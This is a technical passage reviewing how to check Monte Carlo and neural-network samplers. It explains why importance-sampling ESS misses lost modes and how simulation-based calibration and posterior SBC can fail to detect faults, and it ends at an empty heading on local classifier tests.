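Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that the number of draws needed is about exp(D), up to a factor of exp(s). Here D is the forward Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π/q) over the target, and s is the typical spread of log(π/q) around that average. The estimate is accurate for any function that isn't too large when there are many more draws than this, but is probably wrong for some functions when there are many fewer.

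One of their examples uses tosses of a fair coin to estimate averages for a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7. The proposal is the number of heads in 100 tosses of the fair coin, and the target is the number in 100 tosses of the biased coin. D is 8.2, so the required sample is about 3,700, give or take a factor of about 50. Requiring a small variance would instead call for about 2.8 million draws, because rare, huge weights inflate the variance even when the estimate is usually good.

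In the two-mode example at ε = 10⁻⁶, D is 6.2 and exp(D) is only 500, but a user needs well over a million draws to estimate B's share. The theorem still holds because log(π/q) varies widely, from −0.7 in A to 13.1 in B. Both values are about 7 from D, and exp(7) is about 1,000, so the formula gives a range from less than one draw to about half a million, and even the top of this range is only a rough guide.

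A second version of the theorem, for the relative error in the probability of a single event, is more informative here. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) also examines this case. D is now the average of the log-ratio between the target restricted to the event and the proposal. If the event is "the draw is in B", the ratio is 1/ε everywhere in B, so the spread is zero and the required sample size is 1/ε, or one million. With 40,000 draws, the theorem's upper bound on the chance that the estimated probability of B reaches half its true value is 20 per cent. The actual chance is 4 per cent. But a user can do this calculation only if they already know about B.

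Since D is usually unknown, many users estimate the variance of the weighted average from the draws and stop when it is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis call this procedure fundamentally flawed. They proved that, for any small tolerance, the estimated variance will very probably have fallen below it by a sample size that is the same for every target and proposal. But the number of draws that importance sampling needs can be arbitrarily large. Their bound on the sample size is astronomical (about 2 × 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1), so the theorem shows only that the procedure can fail in principle. In the coin example, however, the estimated standard deviation stayed small throughout a run of a million draws, even where the actual error was not small.

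This is because an estimate of the variance uses the same draws as the estimate it is meant to check. In the two-mode example, which is an extreme case, the true variance of a single weight is about 250,000, almost all of it due to B, but a run that misses B gives an estimated variance of zero. Chatterjee and Diaconis did not prove their theorem for self-normalised statistics such as the weight ESS, but the example shows that the ESS can fail in the same way.

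They suggest dividing the largest weight by the sum of all the weights, averaging this ratio over repeated runs, and treating the sample as large enough if the average is below, say, 0.01. This works in the coin example, and they give a partial proof for a class of models from statistical physics. They also give a counterexample in which the proposal is uniform on N points, and the target puts slightly more than half of its probability on one point and spreads the rest evenly over the others. With N = 1,000,000, the weight is 500,000.5 at that point and ½ at every other, practically the same as in the two-mode example, and the check passes long before the sample is large enough.

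For the two-mode network, a single run whose 40,000 proposals all fall in A gives a ratio of 0.000025. The average over infinitely many runs of this length would be 0.037, which fails the 0.01 threshold, but only because about one run in 25 reaches B. Repeating the run therefore helps by adding proposals, and the user could pool them equally well.

### Support loss and weight misallocation

The two-mode example has the failure built in. In the single-author preprint *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, Xu (2026) found the same failure in trained networks. The target was a mixture of eight normal distributions in 16 dimensions, so Xu could calculate each mode's share exactly. Three normalizing flows, trained on the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, had ESS rates of 0.91, 0.93 and 0.97. Each covered only two of the eight modes and missed between 78 and 87 per cent of the target's mass. A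 sampler that Xu constructed to match one mode and ignore the rest had an ESS rate of about 0.99 and missed 87 per cent of the mass.

Xu measures the missing mass by summing pⱼ − qⱼ over the modes that the network underweights. This sum has two parts: *support loss*, the mass of modes the network never proposes, and *weight misallocation*, the shortfall in modes it proposes too rarely.

ESS does not respond to support loss. Suppose the network covers a set of modes S that holds a share ω of the target, and reproduces the target perfectly there. Then q = π/ω on S, so every weight is π_u/q = Zω. Because the weights are constant, the ESS rate is exactly 1, however small ω is. Xu also proved that if log q for an imperfect network is within δ of its ideal value everywhere on S, the limiting ESS rate is at least exp(−4δ), which does not depend on ω. With δ = 0.01, the rate is at least 0.96, however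 much of the target the network misses.

Choosing between networks by ESS can therefore favour the worse one. For the two-mode target in 20 dimensions, a network that covers both modes equally but makes their variance 30 per cent too large in every direction has an ESS rate of 0.58. A network that reproduces mode A perfectly and ignores mode B has an observed rate of 1.

The same weights contain another clue, because their average estimates the normalising constant. If the network covers only S,

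E_q[w] = ∫_S π_u(x) dx = Z(1 − support loss).

A user who knows Z from another source can divide the average weight by Z to find the support loss. But if the network proposes every mode, the average weight is Z however wrong its proportions are. Comparing normalising constants therefore cannot detect weight misallocation, no matter how many draws the user takes.

Xu tested both results on samplers with known faults. Some proposed every mode but in the wrong proportions, and others also dropped the lightest quarter of the modes. The second target, Many-Well, has 32 modes in 16 dimensions. The last column gives 1 minus the ratio of the average weight to Z, which should equal the support loss.

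| Target and fault | Support loss | Weight misallocation | ESS rate | Shortfall in average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight normals, modes dropped | 0.104 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.104 |
| Eight normals, modes dropped and the rest given equal shares | 0.104 | 0.059 | 0.937 | 0.104 |
| Eight normals, all modes given equal shares | 0 | 0.180 | 0.843 | 0.003 |
| Many-Well, all modes given equal shares | 0 | 0.637 | 0.144 | 0.005 |

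ESS falls when the proportions are wrong, but it does not measure how much mass is in the wrong place. In another of Xu's Many-Well samplers, the misallocation was lower, at 0.540, but the ESS rate was only 0.013. This happens because a single mode with a very small qⱼ can dominate the sum in the formula 1/Σ(pⱼ²/qⱼ).

Misallocation is also less harmful than support loss for a user who corrects the network's draws. If q is computed correctly and each mode receives enough proposals, the importance weights or the accept/reject step restore the right proportions, and a low ESS only means that this takes more draws. The misallocation remains for samplers without a computable density, because the user cannot calculate weights. Xu trained two samplers of this type on Many-Well with the same architecture and nearly the same settings. One reached a single mode and the other reached all 32 in the wrong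 proportions, yet both had about 56 or 57 per cent of the mass missing.

The boundary between the two faults depends on the length of the run. Strictly speaking, the two-mode network has no support loss, because it gives B a positive probability, and the average of infinitely many weights would be exactly Z. But half of that average comes from proposals in B, which occur once in a million proposals. In 96 per cent of runs of 40,000 proposals, none lands in B and the average is Z/2, the same as if B were outside the network's support.

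*Detecting and Mitigating Mode-Collapse for Flow-based Sampling of Lattice Field Theories* (Nicoli, Anders and colleagues, 2023) handles this with an *effective support*, the set of points where q(x) is more than some small fraction c of π(x). If a share m of the target lies outside this set, all N draws miss that share with probability of about 1 − cNm. For B, c is 2ε and m is ½, which again gives 0.96. The definition compares q with π because even a perfect network has a low density everywhere when the target is spread over a very large volume.

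Comparing normalising constants requires a value of Z that does not come from the network. Xu obtained one by sequential Monte Carlo, which moves a population of points from a simple distribution to the target through a series of intermediate distributions and estimates Z along the way. This can require a lot of computation and be inaccurate. For the first two samplers in the table, it gave a support loss of about 0.06 instead of 0.104. On a rotated and stretched version of Many-Well, the estimated missing mass was still wrong by 0.11 on average after 2.8 times the computation used to train the network.

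The errors also tend to hide missing modes. A reference sampler that has not yet found all the modes underestimates Z, so the network's own average looks complete. If both the network and the reference sampler miss B, both give Z/2 and the comparison shows no missing mass.

### Forward and reverse ESS

*Gradients should stay on Path* (2022) distinguishes two ways of estimating the same ESS rate. The *reverse* estimate is the one defined above, which uses draws from the network. The *forward* estimate uses draws from the target. They agree in the limit because, with normalised weights w = π/q,

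E_q[w²] = ∫ (π/q)² q dx = ∫ (π/q) π dx = E_π[w],

so the limiting ESS rate is 1/E_π[w]. To estimate it, one averages the weights over draws from the target and takes the reciprocal. If Z is unknown, the same draws provide it, since the average of q/π_u over the target is 1/Z. *SE(3) Equivariant Augmented Coupling Flows* (2023) uses these formulas to report both estimates.

In the two-mode example, half of the target draws are in B and have weight 500,000. The average weight is therefore about 250,000, and the forward estimate is close to the true rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶. Ten independent target draws have a 99.9 per cent chance of including at least one from B, whereas it would take ten million network draws to expect ten from B. Yet *Analytic Bijections for Smooth and Interpretable Normalizing Flows* (2026) notes that the reverse estimate is the usual one, and warns that it is not sensitive to missing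 modes.

A user with good draws from the target could average over them directly and would rarely need the network. Nicoli and colleagues describe an exception in physics. To obtain the free energy, −T log Z, physicists normally run many Markov chains at different parameter values, starting from one where the free energy is known, and add up the differences in free energy between successive values. With a flow, they need draws at only one parameter value, and they can use these draws both to train the flow by minimizing the forward divergence and to estimate Z.

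One test used a field theory with 64 × 8 grid points, at parameters where the distribution has two modes. A flow trained on the reverse divergence gave biased free energies compared with a Hamiltonian Monte Carlo baseline. If a flow has lost one of two equal modes, the average of π_u/q over its own draws gives Z/2, which makes the free energy too high by T log 2. The average of q/π_u over correct target draws still gives 1/Z, so the two estimates of Z differ by a factor of two, which reveals the missing mode.

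This comparison fails if the target draws come from a chain that is itself stuck in A. Then q/π_u is 2/Z at every draw, so the second estimate of the constant is also Z/2. The weights are constant, so the forward ESS rate is 1. The draws must come from a method that can reach the modes the network may have lost. Hackett and colleagues could reach both modes by reversing the sign of the field, but for most targets nobody has an equivalent move.

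### When the network outputs the wrong density

All of these checks assume that the network samples from the density q that it outputs. The earlier example network draws from B one time in ten but outputs a density that gives half the mass to each mode. Every weight is 1, so the ESS is 40,000, the weights have no tail from which to estimate Pareto k, and the average weight equals Z. The forward ESS rate is also 1, even with perfect draws from the target, because its formula uses the density that the network outputs, not where its proposals land.

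Counting the proposals in B would expose the discrepancy. According to the density, about 20,000 of the 40,000 should fall there, but only about 4,000 do. The user can make this comparison for any region whose probability under q is easy to calculate, without knowing anything about the target.

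## Checking the sampler on simulated data: simulation-based calibration

In a Bayesian problem, the user can test the sampler on simulated data sets whose true parameter values they know. For each data set, they draw a parameter value from the prior, simulate data from it, run the sampler on those data and check where the true value falls among the sampler's draws. The checks on chains and weights use only points that the chains or the network have reached. In this test, the true value comes from the prior, so it can fall in a mode that the network never proposes.

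A single trial is weak evidence, because a correct sampler's 95 per cent interval misses the true value one time in twenty, while a sampler whose intervals are far too wide almost never misses it. *Simulation-based calibration* (SBC) therefore repeats the trial on many simulated data sets. Cook, Gelman and Rubin proposed an early version in 2006, based on the quantile of the true value among the draws. It could raise false alarms, because L draws allow only L + 1 different quantiles and because MCMC draws are correlated. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) applied this test to a linear regression that Stan handles very accurately, and the test still indicated serious errors. The paper's own version of SBC uses ranks instead.

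1. Draw a true value θ* from the prior p(θ).
2. Simulate a data set y from p(y|θ*).
3. Run the sampler on y and keep L approximately independent draws.
4. Count the draws below θ*. This count is the rank, a whole number from 0 to L.
5. Repeat for N data sets and plot a histogram of the ranks. It should be flat.

If there are several parameters, the user makes one histogram for each. The method requires drawing parameters from a prior and simulating data, so it does not apply to targets that are not posteriors, such as lattice fields.

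### Why the ranks are uniform

Steps 1 and 2 produce the pair (θ*, y) with density p(θ*)p(y|θ*), which equals p(y)p(θ*|y) by Bayes' theorem. Drawing θ* first and then y therefore gives the same joint distribution as drawing y first and then θ* from the posterior. So for any given y, the true value θ* is a draw from the posterior.

A correct sampler adds L more independent draws from the same posterior. Since all L + 1 draws are independent and come from one distribution, θ* is equally likely to have any rank among them, so each rank has probability 1/(L + 1). This is true for each y, so it is also true when averaged over y.

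The same argument shows what a faulty sampler does. Let z be the probability that the sampler's distribution gives to values below θ*. Each draw falls below θ* with probability z, so

Pr(rank = r | z) = (L choose r) zʳ(1 − z)^(L−r).

For a correct sampler, z is uniform between 0 and 1, and integrating over z gives each rank r probability 1/(L + 1). For a faulty sampler, the histogram of ranks is a slightly blurred version of the distribution of z.

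The formula assumes independent draws. Correlated draws cluster together, so the true value falls near one end of the ranking more often, which produces spikes at ranks 0 and L even if the sampler is correct. Talts and colleagues therefore thin each chain until it has about L effective draws, and run it longer if its ESS is too low.

### How common faults appear in the histogram

We first restate the two-mode example as a Bayesian problem. Suppose an instrument measures the size of θ but not its sign, with a normal error of variance 1, and the prior is uniform from −100 to 100. If the reading is 5, the posterior is almost exactly the two-mode target, with mode A near −5 and mode B near +5. Other readings move the modes, which remain equally probable and, unless the reading is close to zero, well separated.

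The table gives the expected number of ranks in the lowest and highest of 20 bins after 1,000 simulated data sets, if L is large. Rows 2 to 4 assume a normal posterior. Rows 5 and 6 use the sign example, with A as the negative mode for every data set.

| Sampler | Lowest bin | Highest bin |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 50 |
| Standard deviation half the correct size | 205 | 205 |
| Standard deviation twice the correct size | below 1 | below 1 |
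| Centre one standard deviation too low | 4 | 260 |
| Never leaves mode A | 25 | 525 |
| Draws from B one time in ten, but outputs a density of half A and half B | 28 | 250 |
| Ignores the data and returns the prior | 50 | 50 |

Posteriors that are too narrow give a ∪-shaped rank histogram, because the truth often falls outside the draws, while posteriors that are too wide give a ∩-shaped one. If the draws are biased low, the truth tends to rank high among them and the histogram slopes upward to the right. If they are biased high, it slopes downward.

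SBC detects the network that proposes B once in a million steps, although its chains had an R-hat of 1.00 and its weights were constant. Half of the true values are positive, and for nearly all of those, every draw is negative. With 99 draws per data set, about half of the ranks would be 99, a rank that a correct sampler produces 1% of the time. Ten data sets would usually be enough to notice this excess. SBC also detects the network with the false density, which no number of extra chains or weights would have revealed.

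Talts and colleagues tested SBC on faults that occur in practice, using 100 draws per data set. They simulated a regression coefficient from a prior with standard deviation 10 but fitted the model with a prior of standard deviation 1, and got the expected ∪ shape. On the eight-schools model, the histogram showed that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo overestimated the variation between schools in the formulation with the narrow funnel. Both tests used 10,000 data sets. In a third test, with 1,000 data sets, they checked a fast approximation that epidemiologists had used to map HIV in Kenya. The histogram stayed within the range expected by chance, but it missed a small error that appeared in a plot of the cumulative distribution of ranks, which showed slightly too many low ranks.

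### A sampler that ignores the data

The last row of the table shows a well-known gap in SBC. If a sampler ignores y and returns draws from the prior, the true value and the L draws again share a single distribution, here the prior, so the ranks are uniform. Many researchers took this to be an inherent limit of SBC.

Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, showed that the limit came from ranking only the parameters. The user can rank any *test quantity* f(θ, y) that depends on both parameters and data. The proof still works, because for a given y the values f(θ*, y), f(θ₁, y), …, f(θ_L, y) are still independent draws from one distribution if the sampler is correct. (If some values are equal, the user picks a rank at random among the tied positions.)

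The most useful such quantity in their experiments was the joint likelihood p(y|θ), the probability of the whole data set given the parameters. The true value generated the data, so it tends to fit them better than an unrelated draw from the prior. For a single observation whose noise is as large as the spread of a normal prior, the true value has a higher likelihood than a prior draw about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a draw from the correct posterior. If a sampler returns the prior, the likelihood ranks of the true values therefore cluster at the high end.

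Modrák and colleagues tried this on a model with two unknown means and a known correlation of 0.8. They used three observations unless the table lists a different number.

| Fault | Ranks of the two means | Ranks of the joint likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Sampler returns the prior | Pass | Fail after a handful of data sets |
| Sampler ignores one observation of 3 | Pass | Fail after about 20 data sets |
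| Sampler ignores one observation of 20 | Pass | Only a small discrepancy after 1,000 data sets |
| Sampler drops the correlation between the means | Pass | First of the quantities to show serious problems |

When the sampler ignored one of 20 observations, the likelihood of that observation alone revealed the fault fairly quickly. But a user would have to suspect that observation or test all 20.

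The joint likelihood is not always the best quantity to rank. In another case, Modrák and colleagues tested three ways of coding a set of probabilities in increasing order. One derivation had an exponent that was off by one, which caused a bias too small to notice in an informal check. The smallest probability and the prior density exposed the error quickly, but the joint likelihood was slow to reveal it. Modrák and colleagues recommend ranking every parameter and the joint likelihood by default, plus a few quantities that matter for the user's purpose. Each additional quantity raises the chance of a false alarm.

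In the sign example, the joint likelihood cannot detect the missing mode. It depends only on the size of θ, so its distribution is the same in A and B, and a sampler that never leaves A still gives uniform likelihood ranks. Detecting the missing mode requires a quantity that depends on the sign of θ.

Modrák and colleagues also proved that one test quantity detects every error. It is the correct posterior density divided by the density of the distribution the sampler draws from. If its ranks are uniform in the limit of many draws and data sets, the two distributions are the same, except perhaps on a set of probability zero. They call this quantity impractical because computing it requires the correct posterior.

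For a network with a computable density, however, this ratio is the importance weight up to the constant Z. Ranks depend only on the order of values within one data set, so Z does not affect them. A user can test the network's own draws by ranking the weight of the true value among the weights of the draws. In the sign example with ε = 10⁻⁶, every true value in B would have a million times the weight of the draws in A. This test fails if the network outputs a false density. The network that draws B one time in ten gives every point the same weight, so the weights all tie and the ranks are random.

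### How many data sets a fault must affect

SBC averages over all the data sets it simulates, so a fault that affects only a few of them is hard to see. With 1,000 data sets and 20 bins, a correct sampler puts 50 ranks in each bin on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 6.9. To raise one bin's expected count by three standard deviations, a fault has to move about 21 ranks into it from other bins, which is about 2 per cent of the data sets.

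If the fault moves a share f of the ranks, the same calculation for N data sets is

fN = 3√(N × 0.05 × 0.95), so N ≈ 0.43/f².

Testing for a fault that affects one data set in 10,000 requires about 43 million fits. At a minute per fit, this would take one processor about 82 years, or a thousand processors a month. Even then, the count would exceed the three-standard-deviation line only about half the time, because it also fluctuates downwards. A 90 per cent chance of detection requires about twice as many fits.

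Finer bins help if the fault always produces the same extreme rank. With 999 draws per data set, a correct sampler gives the maximum rank in one fit per 1,000 on average, and about 900,000 fits are enough to detect a fault that adds one more maximum rank per 10,000 fits. But each fit then needs 999 nearly independent draws. Whatever the test quantity, the simulations must also include an affected data set, and a 95 per cent chance of including at least one requires about 30,000 data sets. Even then, one extra maximum rank would go unnoticed among the roughly 30 that a correct sampler produces.

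Users can rarely run so many fits. The fits can at least run in parallel, and a network that takes the data as an input needs training only once. Researchers call such a network *amortised*, because one round of training serves all the data sets it will handle. If the user instead trains a new network for each data set, SBC requires a round of training per repetition. At one to two GPU-weeks per network, as in the early lattice experiments of Albergo and colleagues, 1,000 repetitions would take roughly 20 to 40 GPU-years. SBC would then test the training procedure but not the particular network that the user runs on the real data.

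A supplier who knows roughly what the user's data will look like can choose a very small f. Work in cryptography shows that black-box testing can miss behaviour that someone has deliberately tied to particular inputs.

### Opposite errors that cancel

SBC can also miss a fault that affects every data set. Suppose a sampler produces each draw by first picking a number v uniformly between 0 and 1. On half of the data sets, it returns the v² quantile of the correct posterior, so v = 0.5 gives the 25th percentile. On the other half, it returns the 1 − (1 − v)² quantile, so v = 0.5 gives the 75th percentile. The draws are too low in the first group and too high in the second.

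In the first group, the probability that z is below t is t², so high ranks are too common. In the second group, this probability is 2t − t², so low ranks are too common. The average of the two is exactly t, so the histogram for θ is flat however many data sets the user simulates.

The errors can be large. If θ has a 50 per cent chance of exceeding some threshold, the sampler gives a probability of 29 per cent for data sets in the first group and 71 per cent for those in the second. Checking how often the intervals contain the true value would not reveal these errors either, because the central 90 per cent interval has exactly 90 per cent coverage in both groups.

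Modrák and colleagues proved that any wrong sampler that passes SBC must have errors that cancel in this way. If the ranks of a test quantity are uniform within every subset of data sets, the sampler's distribution for that quantity is exactly right. A wrong sampler that passes overall must therefore have non-uniform ranks in some subset.

The user could look for this subset by splitting the simulations into groups, but every split leaves fewer data sets per group and adds another test. Changing the test quantity so that the errors add up is more efficient. If the user knows how to divide the data sets, using −θ in the first group and θ in the second makes low ranks too common in both, with no loss of data.

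Modrák and colleagues built a similar sampler for their model with two means. Its errors went in opposite directions depending on whether the average of the data was positive or negative. The ranks of the means passed the check. The absolute value of a mean exposed the fault almost immediately, and the joint likelihood exposed it after many more simulations, although they warn that it would not always do so. They consider such samplers unlikely to arise from an honest mistake, because constructing one took careful work. This is reasonable reassurance about accidents, but not about a supplier willing to do that work.

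Milder cancellation does occur by accident. In *Approximate posterior recalibration*, Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026) ran a fast approximate method on 1,000 data sets simulated from the eight-schools model. Compared with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the method gave posteriors for the overall mean effect that were too narrow and off-centre, by amounts that varied between data sets and averaged about zero. Making the posteriors about twice as wide would have corrected their width, but they had to be 2.4 to 2.6 times as wide to make up for being off-centre too and contain the true value as often as they should. A single widening factor can give correct coverage on average while leaving each posterior centred in the wrong place.

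### Trained networks do not err equally on all inputs

Much of the evidence on trained inference networks comes from *simulation-based inference*, in which researchers can run a simulator but cannot calculate its likelihood. They train a network on simulated pairs of parameters and data, and often use its output as the posterior, with no accept/reject step.

In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) tested several such methods, along with older ones that do not use networks, on seven problems ranging from a toy model to gravitational waves. They measured *expected coverage*, the fraction of simulated data sets for which a region meant to contain the true parameter values with a given probability actually contains them. All the methods could produce overconfident posteriors, with regions that were too small. Averaging the posteriors of several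 networks raised the coverage.

They also explain why measuring closeness to the true posterior is not enough. In one example, a classifier scored 0.7 at telling an overconfident approximation from the true posterior, and the same for an overcautious one (a score of 0.5 would mean it could not tell the approximation from the true posterior). But only the overconfident approximation would lead a scientist to rule out plausible values. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026), which builds on this work, argues that perfect approximation is unattainable and that avoiding overconfidence is a more realistic aim.

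Like a rank histogram, expected coverage averages over data sets, so it can hide errors on some of them. If 95 per cent regions always contain the true value for nine tenths of the data sets but do so only half the time for the rest, the average coverage is exactly 95 per cent. Hermans and colleagues point out that good expected coverage guarantees nothing about any single posterior.

If an overconfident network is used as an MCMC proposal, the accept/reject step can correct its draws, although chains may get stuck in the tails. SBC can therefore give different results on the network's own draws than on the finished chains, so a user who relies on the chains should run SBC on the chains.

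A network trained on simulated pairs is arguably unlikely to lose a whole mode, because its training minimises the forward Kullback-Leibler divergence, averaged over data sets, and simulated true values fall in every mode. Dax, Heimel and Louppe (2026), in *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning*, infer that a high weight ESS is strong evidence that such a network's posterior is accurate. They would expect a failure on unfamiliar input to make the whole posterior worse, which would lower the ESS, rather than to remove one mode and leave the rest accurate.

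This is plausible for a large accidental omission. It does not cover flows trained on the reverse divergence, which Xu found could miss most of the target despite a high ESS. The forward divergence also penalises rare omissions only lightly. In the two-mode example at ε = 10⁻⁶, the divergence is 6.2 for an affected data set. If one data set in 10,000 is affected, the average rises by 0.0006, and as Dax and colleagues note, the lowest possible training loss is unknown. A supplier who wanted to remove a mode would also not have to use this objective.

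### When the real data are unlike the simulated ones

*Bayesian Workflow* (2020) emphasises that Bayesian inference is calibrated on average over the prior, but generally not at any single parameter value. The prior therefore determines which data sets SBC tests. Cai and colleagues point out that in complicated models the prior can cover large regions that the real data rule out. Suppose a model has ten parameters with independent priors, and for each parameter the data are compatible with only a tenth of the prior probability. A simulated true value then falls in the relevant region, on average, once in ten billion draws. Even a thousand perfect fits would provide almost no evidence about how the sampler behaves there.

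The user can narrow the prior if they can justify it, or test only simulated data sets that resemble plausible real ones. Modrák and colleagues suggest the second option when the user knows something that is hard to express as a prior, such as how much an outcome varies across a population. Posterior SBC goes further by using the posterior from the real data as a new prior.

A broad prior can also make the network less accurate on the observed data. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (2026) divides a network's error on those data into two parts. The first depends on how densely the training simulations cover that kind of data, and a prior that generates many extreme data sets can increase this part by using up the network's capacity. The second is extrapolation error, which arises when the observed data lie outside what the simulator can produce.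 The paper's theory bounds only the first part.

SBC cannot measure extrapolation error because all its data come from the simulator. Real data often contain things the simulator leaves out, such as recording errors. *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024) examines this for a standard psychological model of how people choose quickly between two options. False response times were added to the test data, some as short as 0.01 seconds and others of 20 seconds or more. Networks trained on clean simulations were highly sensitive to this contamination, and adding contaminated examples to the training data made them more robust.

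Some of this sensitivity comes from the model rather than the network, because even an exact posterior can move a long way in response to one outlier if the model doesn't allow for outliers. *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference* (2026) proves under mild assumptions that the posterior is not robust to outliers when a network learns the likelihood, and proposes a different loss function to limit their influence. To find out whether the network is wrong, a user has to compare its output with the correct posterior for the same contaminated data.

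The guide to the software package *BayesFlow 2* (2026) contrasts amortised networks with MCMC on this point. When the data are unlike the simulations, a network's output can drift away from the posterior the model implies, towards something that reflects the network's training data and architecture. An MCMC sampler with a learned proposal is in between. Its accept/reject step uses the model's likelihood at the real data, but if the network proposes points as though the data were more like the simulations, the chains may never reach the region where the correct posterior lies, even if the network has passed SBC on every simulated data set.

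## Checking the sampler at the data actually observed

Simulation-based calibration shows how a sampler performs on average over data sets simulated from the prior, but a user with one real data set wants to know whether it works on that one. Several tests therefore focus on the observed data or try to extend a result from simulated data to the observed data. All of these tests need true parameter values to compare with the sampler's draws, and where these values come from largely determines whether a test can reveal a missed mode.

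### Posterior SBC

An analyst can apply Bayes' theorem in stages, using the posterior from the observed data y_obs as the prior for any further data. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) uses this to repeat SBC with the posterior in place of the prior.

1. Run the sampler on y_obs and draw a value θ′ from its output.
2. Simulate a new data set y from p(y|θ′).
3. Run the sampler on y and y_obs together, and keep L approximately independent draws.
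4. Find the rank of θ′ among these draws.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for many values of θ′ and plot the ranks.

For a correct sampler, the ranks are uniform for the same reason as in ordinary SBC. Once y is known, θ′ and the draws in step 3 all come from p(θ|y, y_obs).

Step 3 must include the old data because a fit to y alone would start from the original prior, and θ′ did not come from that prior. Cai and colleagues warn of a related problem in their work on recalibration. In a simple normal model, averaging over parameters drawn from the posterior left even exact inferences miscalibrated, except in extreme cases.

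Säilynoja and colleagues compared posterior SBC with ordinary SBC in three case studies. The first was a model of 50 groups with five observations each, which they coded in two mathematically equivalent ways. Both versions can give Hamiltonian Monte Carlo a narrow funnel to explore, but they do so on different kinds of data. Ordinary SBC with 500 repetitions showed no noticeable fault in either version. Posterior SBC showed that one version was miscalibrated on a data set with large differences between groups and little noise. It also showed that the other version often overestimated the variation between groups on a data set with small differences between groups and a lot of noise. R-hat and the sampler's warnings also indicated problems, but not the direction or size of the errors.

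The second study fitted a predator-prey model to records of hare and lynx pelts from 1900 to 1920. Ordinary SBC took 6.5 hours for 250 repetitions and indicated a possible fault in the ranks of the joint likelihood. Posterior SBC took 2.5 hours for 500 repetitions and found none. Many parameter values drawn from the broad prior produced unrealistic populations that were slow to fit, and the real data ruled these values out.

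In the third study, neural networks approximated the posteriors of two models of human decision-making. Both networks passed ordinary SBC. Posterior SBC was then run on two real data sets. It showed a minor fault in the first network on one data set, and severe miscalibration of one parameter in the second network on both. Amortised networks can produce all the refits for such tests in seconds.

The combined data set is usually twice as large as the original, so its posterior may be much narrower. Säilynoja and colleagues suggest using only part of the observed data in step 1 if this is a concern.

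### A region that the sampler always misses

Posterior SBC takes its true values from the sampler under test. Suppose that for any data D, this sampler returns the correct posterior restricted to a region S:

p_S(θ|D) = p(θ|D)/P(S|D) for θ in S, and 0 elsewhere.

In step 1, θ′ then comes from p_S(θ|y_obs). This is a valid probability distribution, so it can serve as the prior for step 2. By Bayes' theorem, the distribution of θ′ given the new data y is proportional to

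p_S(θ′|y_obs) p(y|θ′) ∝ p(θ′|y_obs) p(y|θ′) ∝ p(θ′|y, y_obs) for θ′ in S,

and 0 elsewhere. Rescaled to total 1, this is p_S(θ|y, y_obs), which is exactly what the sampler returns in step 3. The true value and the L draws therefore come from the same distribution, and the ranks are exactly uniform.

The share of the posterior inside S does not matter, whether it is 99 per cent or a billionth. A different test quantity or more repetitions would not help, because θ′ and the draws have the same distribution given y.

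The argument also applies to errors other than omission. If the sampler multiplies every posterior by the same function g(θ) and rescales, it samples exactly from the posteriors under a prior proportional to p(θ)g(θ). Posterior SBC never draws from the user's prior, so it cannot detect the change. A network that outputs a false density can have this effect, because its chain converges to the target multiplied by q′/q. The ranks are uniform if that ratio is the same function of θ in every fit.

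The table compares the two kinds of SBC on samplers from the previous section. It gives the expected number of ranks in the highest of 20 bins after 1,000 repetitions. Rows 2 and 3 assume a normal posterior, a flat prior and new data as informative as the old. Rows 4 and 5 use the instrument that measures the size of θ but not its sign.

| Sampler | Ordinary SBC | Posterior SBC |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 50 |
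| Standard deviation half the correct size | 205 | 149 |
| Centre one standard deviation too low | 260 | 88 |
| Never leaves mode A | 525 | 50 |
| Draws from B one time in ten, but outputs a density of half A and half B | 250 | 50 |

Even the fault in the third row partly cancels. The sampler's centre is too low in both fits, so θ′ is also too low and sits only about 0.3 standard deviations above the centre of the second fit. The fault in the fourth row cancels completely. Every θ′ is negative, a new reading carries no information about the sign, and the refit again returns only negative values. In ordinary SBC, half of the true values are positive.

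Säilynoja and colleagues recognise that a bias could in principle persist in this way, but consider it "very unlikely". This is reasonable for most accidental errors, which tend to change with the data. For example, a funnel changes shape when more data arrive. Errors can also change between fits if the user trains a new network each time and training loses one of the two modes at random. If the first fit kept only A, about half of the refits would keep only B. All the draws from those refits would lie above θ′, so their ranks would be 0.

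The remark does not hold for a network that never proposes points outside a fixed region S. The accept/reject step helps to hide this omission because it corrects the network's errors inside S. A chain that starts in S and can move freely there converges to exactly the restricted posterior that the derivation assumes. A programmer might also cause the omission by accident, for example by having the network generate the logarithm of θ, which makes every proposed θ positive.

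A supplier could also make the omission depend on the user's data, and ordinary SBC would probably miss it. Every refit in posterior SBC includes y_obs, so an omission triggered by y_obs would occur in all of them, and the ranks would still be uniform.

The hare and lynx study involved a harmless version of the same problem. The posterior had a narrow mode with most of the mass and a broad mode with very little, and Säilynoja and colleagues used Pathfinder to start the chains in the narrow mode. If no chain had left that mode, the ranks would have been uniform however much mass the broad mode had.

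They also expect posterior SBC to reveal numerical errors in an equation solver, because such errors are unlikely to stay consistent as data accumulate. This requires simulating the new data with a more accurate solver. If the same flawed solver produces both the simulations and the likelihood, the ranks are uniform because the two define a consistent model, even though it isn't the intended one.

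The refits provide many extra proposals. In the two-mode example at ε = 10⁻⁶, 500 refits of 40,000 steps make 20 million proposals, and about 20 land in B if ε stays the same. Those 20 would barely change the rank histogram, but each would freeze a chain, so the user should record rejection streaks in the refits as well. At ε = 10⁻⁹, there is only a 2 per cent chance that at least one proposal lands in B.

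### Local classifier tests

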